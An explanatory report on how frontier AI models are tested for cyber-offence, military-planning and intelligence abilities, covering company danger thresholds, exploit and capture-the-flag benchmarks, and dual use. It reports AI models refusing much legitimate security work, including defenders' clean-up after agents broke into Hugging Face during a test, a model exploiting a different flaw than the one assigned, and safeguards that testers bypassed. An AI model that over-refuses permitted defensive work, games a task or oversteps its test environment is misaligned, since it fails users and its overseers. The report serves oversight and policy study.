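# Assessing frontier AI models for cyber warfare, military planning and intelligence work

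## What is assessed, and why dual use makes it hard

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. The companies that build these models and several governments test them for abilities relevant to national security, usually before release and often again afterwards. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model, withhold it or restrict it to some customers. A very capable model could change what a state, company or criminal group can do in fields such as cyber operations, military planning and intelligence work.

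In a typical cyber task, the model tries to break into a network. Testers give it a foothold in a simulated company's computers and see how far it gets towards controlling all of them. In military planning, a staff officer might ask a model to compare possible ways to carry out a mission, known as courses of action. For example, the officer might want the time, fuel and likely losses for crossing a river at a bridge and for taking a longer road. An intelligence task might be to work out who really owns a fleet of tankers from shipping records, company registers, photographs and news reports in several languages.

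Most of the public evidence concerns cyber. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on over 100 experts, has chapters on malicious use that cover criminal content, influence operations, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons, but it has none on military planning or intelligence analysis. This is probably partly because a hacking task has a clear finish, so a computer can grade it thousands of times, while nobody has an answer key for a good plan. Secrecy must also play a part, since the staffs best placed to run tests of planning and analysis have little reason to publish them.

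### Who tests, and since when

Four kinds of organisation do the testing.

- Developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, test their own models and decide whether to release them.
- Outside evaluators work with developers, often under contract. The security firm Irregular, for instance, ran three suites of hacking tests on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and published results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.
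- Civilian government institutes test models from many developers. The two main ones are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- Defence and intelligence agencies run classified tests. In the United States the National Security Agency (NSA) has the leading part.

The practice is recent. In July 2023 seven leading US developers promised the White House that they would test their models before release and let outsiders test them. That autumn President Biden signed an executive order on safe AI, Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and both countries set up AI safety institutes. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service report, notes that US policy has since moved from concern with human values towards protection against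 threats such as cyberattacks. Developers meanwhile wrote their own rules, and twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025.

Models were improving quickly during this time. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models succeeded at apprentice-level hacking tasks under 9% of the time in late 2023, and that the best models succeeded about 50% of the time two years later. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability and gave it to about 50 partner organisations. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* treats this step as a precedent for other dangerous abilities. In June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up voluntary government access to the strongest models before release. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the company's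 highest danger level for cyber, and that only a small group of testers would at first get its most advanced hacking abilities.

### One ability, many users

Dual-use means useful for both legitimate and harmful ends, or for both civilian and military ones. Finding a software flaw, or vulnerability, is the first step towards both attacking a system and repairing it. For two weeks, AISI's own staff used frontier models to look for weaknesses in a staging copy of its research platform. They found and fixed several real ones, which an attacker with the same list could have exploited.

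Military planning and intelligence work have the same dual-use problem. A model that compares routes, supplies and timings well is useful to an army defending its country, the army invading it, and a relief agency moving food through the war zone. A model that can connect scattered records is useful to an analyst tracing tankers, a journalist investigating sanctions evasion, and a hostile intelligence service looking for an officer's home address.

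Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDualEval*, looked for the point at which ordinary security work turns into an attack. They split each of 430 tasks into three jobs: explaining a flaw, building a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real), and building an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw). They counted explanations as safe and exploits as risky. Proofs of concept were harder to classify, because some only crash a program and others are close to a finished exploit. Three security experts therefore rated each proof of concept on a four-level scale, according to how much work an attacker would still have to do.

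The scale does seem to measure something. When the researchers gave one model proofs of concept from the top level, the number of working exploits it produced in 27 tasks rose from 15 to 26. But pairs of experts gave the same rating only 52.5% of the time, and in more than one comparison in six they disagreed about whether a case was safe or risky. An automatic filter, which has to decide in a moment about a stranger's request, is unlikely to do much better than specialists with written guidelines.

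Developers have mostly chosen to err on the side of refusal. The study tested seven closed models, which run only on servers their developers control. Five of them refused every risky request and between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. The three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, rarely refused anything and completed 59% to 64% of the risky tasks that the researchers could check. The refusals therefore most affected people who use only closed models, many of whom are defenders. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test, Hugging Face's defenders found that frontier agents refused critical parts of the clean-up. Saebo and colleagues report that the defenders switched to open-weight models.

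Another way to draw the line would be to test attack and repair side by side and release a model if it repairs better than it attacks. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in five software environments with flaws that were not public. The average repair score was higher in two environments and the average attack score in three. Which score was higher also varied from model to model.

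In their larger sample of 209 publicly known flaws, GPT-5.5 succeeded at 201 attacks and 178 repairs, while the older GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded at 161 attacks and 175 repairs. Comparing each model's repairs with its attacks can make GPT-5.3-Codex look better suited to defence, but only because it was worse at attacking. A defender choosing between the two would lose nothing by taking GPT-5.5, which repaired three more flaws. The attack and repair scores are also not quite comparable, since a repair counts only if it meets conditions that an attack does not have to meet.

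Even a perfect comparison of this kind would not account for timing. Organisations often install a repair weeks or months after it becomes available, as Just Security points out, and attackers can exploit the flaw in the meantime. A model that was as good at repair as at attack could still favour attackers during that delay. Which side benefits also depends heavily on who gets the model first and how quickly they act, which test scores don't measure.

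Dual use may be easier to manage in cyber than in planning or intelligence. Just Security calls early release to defenders uniquely effective in cyber, because defenders can fix vulnerabilities before attackers find them. Planning and intelligence have no obvious equivalent of a patch. An army that gets a planning model a year early gains a year of better plans, but the model will work just as well for its opponent once the opponent gets it.

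### Four terms

Uplift is how much more a person or group can do with a model than with the best tools they would otherwise have. Even an excellent explanation of a well-documented flaw therefore gives little uplift to someone with a search engine. The direct way to measure uplift is a trial in which some people have the model and others do not. AISI ran such a trial in biology and found that non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol compared with a group that had only the internet. Most cyber tests measure what the model does on its own, so inferring uplift from their results requires further argument.

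A capability threshold is a level of ability, defined in advance, at which a developer or government commits to extra safeguards or limits. In *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, describes this logic as "if-then": if a model could enable extreme harm without safeguards, the developer adds them, then judges whether the model is safe enough to release with them in place. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Forum concedes that a single test will rarely show whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold, and that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence would.

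Safeguards are the refusals, filters, monitoring and account checks that limit what users can get from a model. AISI has found a way past them in every system it has tested. Getting past the biology safeguards took ten minutes of expert time for one model and over seven hours for another released six months later. AISI suggests that safeguards are easier to build where a dangerous request has few innocent uses, which would make cyber harder to safeguard because innocent uses are so common there. Open-weight models are a bigger problem because users can remove the safeguards.

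Elicitation is the work testers do to get a model's best performance, such as giving it better tools, clearer instructions or more computing time. AISI spent two weeks improving the software around one leading model and raised its score on a set of hacking tasks by nearly ten percentage points without changing the model itself. A low score can therefore mean a weak model or rushed testing, and it is safest to treat most published scores as the minimum a model can do.

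### Ability, access and harm

People who argue about these tests are often answering different questions: what a model can do with its safeguards off, what a user can get from the released product, and what harm results in the world.

Developers test what a model can do separately from what it will do with safeguards in place. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they often run cyber tests before adding any safeguards, again after adding them, and once more as close to release as possible. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a benchmark for turning known flaws into exploits, but the model was tested with the access given to approved security users, so the score doesn't show what an ordinary subscriber could obtain. In a different test, of attempts to talk the model into forbidden cyber help, it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That refusal rate offers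 less protection if someone can ask again, which is why OpenAI also uses filters and account monitoring.

Harm is much harder to establish. Test networks are usually easier to attack than real ones. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI notes that its simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. Attackers have also historically exploited only 5% or 6% of known vulnerabilities.

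Reports of real attacks are useful but limited evidence. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recounts that until 2025 the documented misuse was mostly assistance with tasks like phishing messages and translation. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that state-sponsored Chinese hackers had used its models to automate 80% to 90% of the work in an espionage campaign, but the campaign had about 30 targets and only a handful of successful intrusions. Bengio and colleagues think it is unknown whether AI has made attacks more frequent overall, partly because a rise in recorded attacks may only reflect better detection.

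The Hugging Face break-in does not fit neatly into this scheme, because no malicious user was involved. The agents did real damage during a test, before release was at issue. Testing the strongest models' abilities with the safeguards off is now a risk in itself.

### Danger and adoption

Governments assess these models for danger, meaning whether a model would help an adversary, and for adoption, meaning whether it is good enough for their own forces and agencies to rely on. The US government initiated both kinds of assessment within three days in June 2026. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the NSA's director decides which models have advanced enough cyber abilities to count as "covered frontier models". A presidential memorandum then told national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available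 to their staff and, according to the Congressional Research Service's summary, to ensure that the systems they adopt are reliable, robust and controllable.

The same success rate can be high enough to indicate danger but too low for military planning. Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network in three of ten attempts. That is a serious finding in an assessment of danger, because an attacker can often try again and may need only one success. A planning staff would stop using software that produced a sound plan only three times in ten.

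Tests for danger and tests for adoption should also differ. A danger test should measure the best performance that a skilled and patient adversary could get from the model, while an adoption test should measure what a tired officer gets on an ordinary day. A model can quite easily be both too dangerous to publish and too unreliable to depend on. Refusals count as protection when testing for danger and as faults when testing for adoption. The baseline for danger is the adversary's next-best tool, and for adoption it is the staff's present way of working.

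## How companies define a dangerous level of capability

Before a company can call a test result dangerous, it has to decide which abilities would worry it, and at what level. Large developers record these decisions in their safety frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the nonprofit evaluator METR, compares twelve of these frameworks, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA and four other developers.

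OpenAI and Anthropic each have a voluntary framework that describes what the company thinks it should do. Each also has a second framework to comply with new laws, such as California's SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. Anthropic's cyber levels appear only in this second framework.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the second version of a document first published in December 2023. It covers biological and chemical abilities, cyber abilities, and the ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI's concern is "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

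Each area has two levels of capability, High and Critical. A model at the High level significantly worsens an existing danger, while one at the Critical level creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of danger with no ready precedent.

OpenAI defines a model as High in cyber if it removes the bottlenecks that now limit how many attacks people can carry out. It could do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", meaning systems whose owners have made some effort to protect them, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". The definition introduces these two routes with "including", so others could count too.

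A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- **Zero-days at scale.** With suitable tools and no human help, the model finds unknown flaws and writes working exploits for them, at every level of severity, in "many hardened real-world critical systems".
- **Novel attacks.** Given only a high-level goal, the model devises new strategies for attacking hardened targets and carries them out from start to finish.

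A model can meet either condition without meeting the other. A model that could break into browsers, phones and industrial software through previously unknown flaws, but could not complete a long intrusion, would still be Critical, because the zero-day condition requires exploits for a wide range of systems but does not require sustained attacks. A model that carried out a textbook attack flawlessly from start to finish would not meet the novel-attack condition, though it might well be High.

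OpenAI requires security controls on any model that reaches its High level. Before releasing such a model outside the company, it also requires safeguards against misuse, and before using the model at large scale internally, it requires safeguards against the model acting on its own. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never intends to release it. In 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out what those safeguards would be, so its policy was to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified them.

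OpenAI starts with automated tests and sets in advance, for each one, a score that would suggest a model may have reached the level. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, and give it the best tools available, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. They can follow up with "deep dives", such as expert testing or an outside evaluation. OpenAI makes the final determination without a formula and describes it as a holistic judgement.

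An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designee then decides. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. But the company's leadership appoints the group's members and can decide without consulting the group.

The legal document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* from May 2026, has three cyber tiers, and the top one repeats the Critical wording almost exactly. But the framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, a far lower threshold than thousands of casualties. Since OpenAI uses nearly the same wording for both amounts of harm, it probably did not derive the wording from either.

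### When a level cannot be ruled out

In the same document, OpenAI explains that it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule out the possibility. Testers can be fairly confident that a model is below the threshold if it fails tasks that any dangerous model could do, provided they have tried hard to get its best performance. If the model succeeds, it may or may not be over the threshold, and those tasks can no longer be used to rule it out.

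The rule therefore puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a model is safe. It also applies to more models over time, because each generation passes tests that used to separate harmless models from worrying ones. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on capture-the-flag tasks (hacking puzzles in which the solver must find a hidden piece of text) in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI then began to plan as though every new model could reach High. In February 2026, it deployed the first model that it treated as High for cyber.

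Anthropic had the same difficulty that month with a threshold for automated AI research. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling out a crossing was getting harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which it would have had to do if the model had crossed the threshold.

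OpenAI applied the rule to its Critical level on 7 August 2026. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after a few days of tests on Astra and assessments by experts, it could not rule out Critical cyber ability. It tightened security around the model, paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. By 1 September it had enough further evidence to say that Astra met the threshold.

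These steps were not entirely consistent with OpenAI's expectation in 2025 that it would update its framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August, it was still rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, OpenAI acknowledged that it needed an approach beyond the current framework.

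OpenAI did not halt all development either. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It is unclear whether this broke the "halt" instruction, because the framework does not settle whether failing to rule out Critical triggers a halt, or whether a set of new security controls counts as having specified a Critical standard. On 1 September, OpenAI described the safeguards it considered necessary for Critical abilities, still using the threshold wording from 2025. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release two days later.

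### Many, hardened, meaningful

OpenAI gives no number for "many" and no standard for "hardened", which leaves a lot to judgement, as the Astra decision shows. In its announcement, OpenAI described expert-led tests in which the model built working exploits for a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and mentioned two more zero-days that the model had found during a benchmark. Browsers and operating systems are among the best-defended software, so it's reasonable to expect that a model that can break them can break a lot else. Still, going from a handful of products to "many hardened real-world critical systems" is an inference, and another company with the same wording and results could have decided to wait for more examples.

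"Meaningful" has a similar problem. A Critical ability is one that presents a "meaningful risk" of a new kind of threat, and two careful people could disagree about whether a one-in-a-thousand chance qualifies. OpenAI's requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk is just as open to interpretation. A company can therefore be lenient both when it decides whether a model has crossed the threshold and when it decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

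Anthropic has tried to define its threshold for automated AI research with numbers. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also crosses the threshold if AI progress becomes twice as fast as the best sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and automation plausibly explains a large part of the change. Anthropic rewrote this definition in April 2026 and again in July, and concedes in its changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Fixed benchmark scores are also problematic as thresholds because models can reach the maximum score. Once GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on one exploit benchmark, that test could not measure how far the model was beyond a threshold.

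I think the looseness of OpenAI's wording matters least when a company leans towards caution, as OpenAI did in calling Astra Critical, and most when a rival is about to release a better model.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, has no cyber threshold. It has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research in key fields. Anthropic assesses cyber offence under its separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which sorts models into tiers. The company withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April because of the model's hacking ability, though no cyber threshold in its main policy required this.

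The policy used to be stricter in form. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this commitment with a list of what it plans to do itself and a list of what it thinks the whole industry should do. It does not promise to follow the industry list if other developers don't. It argues that if one careful developer stops while the others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace and the world may end up less safe.

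Anthropic now asks for "a strong argument" that a model will not make catastrophe significantly more likely. This replaces fixed tests and lists of controls. The company makes its case in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer approve the reports and decide how to act on them. If a report relies heavily on the claim that rivals' models already pose the same risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, must also approve it.

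Anthropic still commits to delay in some situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot show that catastrophic risk is contained. But these commitments apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by the threshold for automated AI research, so a model that was very good at hacking but mediocre at research would not trigger them.

OpenAI also allows itself to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI must say so publicly, judge that overall risk will not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the other developer.

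Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". In version 3.0, from September 2025, a model reaches the cyber level if it gives enough help ("uplift") with high-impact attacks to cause additional harm on a severe scale. This threshold is closer to what people fear than a count of exploits, but it is much harder to measure because evaluators must estimate how many more attacks would follow, or how much worse they would be.

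| | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 2, April 2025; rewrite announced August 2026 | May 2026 | 3.4, July 2026 |
| Cyber threshold | High and Critical | Three tiers; the top one matches Critical | None; the separate compliance framework has cyber tiers |
| Evidence | Automated tests, deep dives, overall judgement | Much the same, with safety margins | Evaluations and a written argument about risk |
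| Who decides | Chief executive or designee, on an internal group's advice; the board can reverse | Refers to the Preparedness Framework; an Irish subsidiary's board oversees risk for the EU | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes also the board and trust |
| What must follow | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them | No release while remaining risk is above an acceptable level | Company plans for each threshold; delay only in certain competitive situations |
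| Large-scale manipulation | Removed in 2025 | Listed, with no defined tiers | None; the compliance framework covers it |
| Military planning or intelligence | None | None | None; names weapons development but does not test for it |

### Planning, intelligence and manipulation

None of these three companies has a threshold for military planning or intelligence analysis. The closest is Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which lists weapons development, energy, robotics and AI among the fields where sudden progress could upset the balance of power. Designing weapons is a different task from planning a campaign with existing ones, however, and Anthropic currently evaluates only AI research, because it considers that field easier to assess and better suited to models' strengths.

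Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic explains in its framework why it leaves out planning and intelligence. OpenAI's rules for choosing what to track, which it says Meta's framework helped to inform, suggest some reasons. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with the tools of 2021.

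A good invasion plan could kill thousands of people, but general staffs were planning invasions long before 2021, and nobody has a good way to measure how much a model would improve the plan. The "net new" test would be easier to meet if a model let a militia with no trained staff plan like a professional army. Intelligence work is an even worse fit, because the harm comes later, when someone acts on the analyst's findings.

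Secrecy is probably part of the explanation too. In 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from its main list to a list of subjects for further research, partly because nobody can study nuclear weapons development fully outside a classified setting. War plans are also hard to study fully outside such a setting.

On manipulation, OpenAI included persuasion in its original framework but removed it in version 2. It said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions at the level of society. It would instead rely on rules for how its models behave, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

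A year later OpenAI brought manipulation back in the legal framework, listing election interference and influence operations among the risks it covers. But OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and defines no tiers. It argues that monitoring after release deals with these risks better than testing beforehand. This argument has some merit, because a propaganda campaign is easier to recognise from the pattern of many accounts than from any single answer. But monitoring doesn't address open-weight models, and it doesn't set a level of persuasiveness at which OpenAI would hold a model back.

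Anthropic seems to have moved in the same direction. It did not name manipulation among the risks when it announced its compliance framework in December 2025, but it included it by July 2026. Google DeepMind went further and gave manipulation its own level in version 3.0. A model reaches this level if people could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and so cause severe harm.

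### Companies as their own judges

An obvious objection to these thresholds is that the same companies write them, decide whether their models have crossed them, and can change them when they become inconvenient. Critics can point out that OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework and reached Critical before finishing the promised update, and that Anthropic gave up its promise to pause. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from 2025, raised concerns about the cyber thresholds and noted that OpenAI had not worked out how it would respond to Critical abilities, which it had to do in a hurry a little over a year later.

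The companies reply, first, that rules in a fast-moving field have to change. Anthropic publishes each new version of its policy with a list of the changes, and says that safety levels with fixed lists of controls turned out to be too rigid. This argument is partly fair, since some of its revisions do look like honest fixes to bad definitions. But dropping a promise to pause is a different kind of change from clarifying what "double the rate of progress" means, and a changelog lists both as revisions.

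They also point to outside checks. Anthropic commissions a yearly review of whether it followed its own procedures, and must obtain an external review of a Risk Report if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside groups would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. These checks could catch a company that breaks its rules or overstates its safeguards, but they would do much less to correct a threshold set at the wrong level. Anthropic's yearly review explicitly covers procedure, not outcomes.

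Anthropic agrees with much of the objection. In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) called for a law requiring frontier developers to test for a defined set of catastrophic risks, including offensive cyber operations, and to answer to a government agency with the power to act on the results. Existing laws mostly require companies to publish their frameworks, and let them define "many" themselves.

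The thresholds have still had some effect. In August 2026 OpenAI accepted expensive delays when it could have argued that the evidence on Astra was incomplete. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the framework, because OpenAI was also responding to the Hugging Face break-in, and its two-week pause in training served both purposes.

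## Tests of single hacking skills

To judge whether a model has reached their cyber thresholds, companies start with evidence from tests of one skill at a time, such as finding a flaw in a program or writing an exploit for it.

### Capture-the-flag suites

For a capture-the-flag task, testers build a small simulated system with a weakness. They hide a string of letters and numbers, the flag, where only someone who exploits the weakness should be able to read it. The model gets a goal, a set of rules and a way to run commands. It tries something, reads the result and tries again until it finds the flag or uses up its budget. Testers usually count the budget in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A program then checks the string. This makes grading objective, but the program can't distinguish a flag the model got by hacking the target from one it got some other way.

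AISI sorts its tasks into four tiers by the experience a person would typically need to solve them. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, someone with a technical background but little security experience can usually solve the lowest tier. The apprentice tier takes roughly one to three years of work in security, the practitioner tier three to ten, and the expert tier more than ten. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the firms Crystal Peak Security and Irregular helped build the harder tasks. These tasks cover skills such as breaking cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code).

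The suite had 95 tasks when AISI tested GPT-5.5 in spring 2026. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports expert-tier pass rates of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. No model could complete any expert task before April 2025.

GPT-5.5's lead over Mythos Preview is weak evidence that it is better at these tasks. AISI ran each task about five times, and all four percentages are consistent with a total of 105 attempts, which would imply 21 tasks. If so, GPT-5.5 succeeded on three more attempts than Mythos Preview. AISI had also reported 73% for Mythos Preview earlier that spring, so that model's own score changed by more than the gap between the two models. The 19-point gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 is much less likely to be due to chance.

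In July AISI published results for two open-weight models on 70 of the tasks. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well in all four tiers as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it. Later that month, AISI and CAISI jointly found that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, trailed the leading US closed models.

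Years of experience are only a rough guide to difficulty, so AISI also estimates how long each task would take a human expert. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. From a model's success rates, it then calculates the length of task that the model would complete 80% of the time, which for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes. In February 2026 AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024 for the best models. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the trend, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

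The two ways of grading difficulty, by tier and by length, don't match very well. GPT-5.5 failed more than a quarter of its attempts at expert-tier tasks, yet it solved five of the six longest tasks every time. Some tasks seem to need rare knowledge but little time, while others mostly need persistence, which is easy for a model.

Live contests allow a more direct comparison with people, and their organisers write new puzzles, so a model can't have memorised the answers. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *GPT-5 at CTFs*, entered GPT-5 in three contests. In one of the hardest of that year, it finished 25th of 368 active teams. It took 35 minutes to solve a cryptography puzzle that only 8% of the teams solved. Those teams took a median of almost six hours, though the fastest needed only 25 minutes. The same model had scored 27% on OpenAI's own capture-the-flag test, so a percentage from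 one suite is a poor guide to how a model compares with human hackers.

### Exploit benchmarks

Exploit benchmarks use flaws in real software, usually ones that its makers have already fixed. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each. The model receives the flawed source code, the fix, a short description, compiled copies of the program and standard debugging tools, but no example of an attack. It can experiment freely on its own copy, while the grader runs each submission on a clean one. An attempt ends after 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one tool use. Lee and Brumley limited turns instead of time or money because AI providers differ so much in speed and price.

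Earlier benchmarks often counted a crash as a success, although crashing a program is far easier than taking control of it. ExploitBench has 16 graded steps on five levels:

- reaching the flawed code
- triggering the flaw
- gaining some control inside V8's sandbox, a barrier meant to contain attacks
- gaining control beyond the sandbox
- taking over the program and running code of the attacker's choice

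For many steps, the grader uses a secret random value that changes each time, so a model can't pass just by claiming success.

In May 2026, the eight publicly available models in the study could routinely reach the flawed code and cause crashes. Of these, only GPT-5.5 ran its own code, on one flaw and only when working through OpenAI's coding software. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public, ran its own code on 18 of the 41 flaws.

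Less than four months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model gets five attempts at each flaw and earns full marks if it manages to run its own code in at least one. Otherwise, its mark is the share of the 16 steps that it completed in any of its attempts. Astra's score therefore means that it succeeded at least once on every flaw, but it could still fail quite often. The 78.5% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, includes partial credit, so it is not the share of flaws that Sol could exploit.

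OpenAI also tested the two models on several related skills. The table combines results from the system card and OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 known V8 flaws | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | Exploit 20 V8 flaws disclosed in those months | 5.5% | 39.0% |
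| ExploitGym | Exploit 869 known flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other programs | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Find flaws in two browsers' JavaScript engines | 79.1% | 85.4% |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how 262 compiled programs function | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break 22 targets, nearly all through unknown flaws | 4.5% | 45.5% |

Astra scores less than half as high on ExploitGym as on ExploitBench, even though ExploitGym should be easier because it gives the model an input that already triggers the flaw. One reason is probably the variety of software in ExploitGym. Another is that an AI judge rejects any exploit that relies on a different flaw from the intended one. *ExploitGym* also runs each task with and without standard defences to measure how much the defences help.

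It is hard to check that a model used the right flaw. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026) runs each proof of concept on three builds of the software, including one with the flaw and one with the fix. OpenAI found that the public grader still could not reliably identify which flaw a solution had used, so it added an AI agent to audit each solution.

Benchmarks can also grade difficulty by money. *BountyBench* (2025) uses 40 flaws for which companies paid rewards of between $10 and $30,485.

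### Saturation and contamination

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. ExploitBench became saturated within months of publication. OpenAI has also retired its capture-the-flag set and a benchmark called CVE-Bench, both of which it used to assess its High level.

AISI caps each task at 2.5 million tokens so that its suite can still measure trends. Without the cap, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a task length. Even with the cap, Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks every time. The cap makes results comparable from year to year, but they understate what a model could do for an attacker willing to pay for more tokens.

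Limits can also distort comparisons between models. On the newer ExploitBench set, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, partly because of the 300-turn limit, and 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. Astra's score is seven times the lower figure and a little over three times the higher one, though looser limits might have helped Astra as well.

Test results can also be contaminated if a model saw the answers, or something close to them, during training. Benchmarks built on old flaws are especially exposed because security researchers often publish detailed accounts of how they exploited such flaws. OpenAI found a clear case in ExploitBench, where Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled another V8 flaw from a later year and exploited that instead. This approach could also work for a real attacker, but it isn't the skill the task was meant to measure.

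OpenAI therefore built the second set from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. The score dropped from 100% to 39%, but nobody can tell from these two numbers how much of the drop came from memorised answers, because the tests also differ in other ways. The newer one seems to count only complete success. It also appears to average over repeated attempts, since 39% of 20 is not a whole number, whereas the original gives full marks for one success in five attempts. The newer test's targets include official Chrome releases, and OpenAI warns that some of the 20 flaws may be impossible to exploit fully.

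The 39% is still the better guide to danger, because many users have yet to patch recently disclosed flaws. This test is also the benchmark in which Astra found two zero-days, which it can't have memorised.

Testers have other ways to avoid contamination. SRE-Bench uses 19 programs that its developers wrote privately, in many compiled versions. *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* explains that Irregular keeps the design of its tasks secret and avoids overlap with public challenges. But outsiders can't check whether a secret task is fair or whether its grader works. Tests built on recent flaws are easier to check, but they quickly become outdated because the next model may train on published accounts of those flaws.

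### Irregular's tests on real systems

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* tries to address both problems by using current phones, databases, networks and online services with their normal defences in place. Irregular sets an objective that it can verify, such as reading protected data, but plants no flaw and gives no hint about where to look. Some tasks require the model to find a new flaw, so there is no published answer for it to remember.

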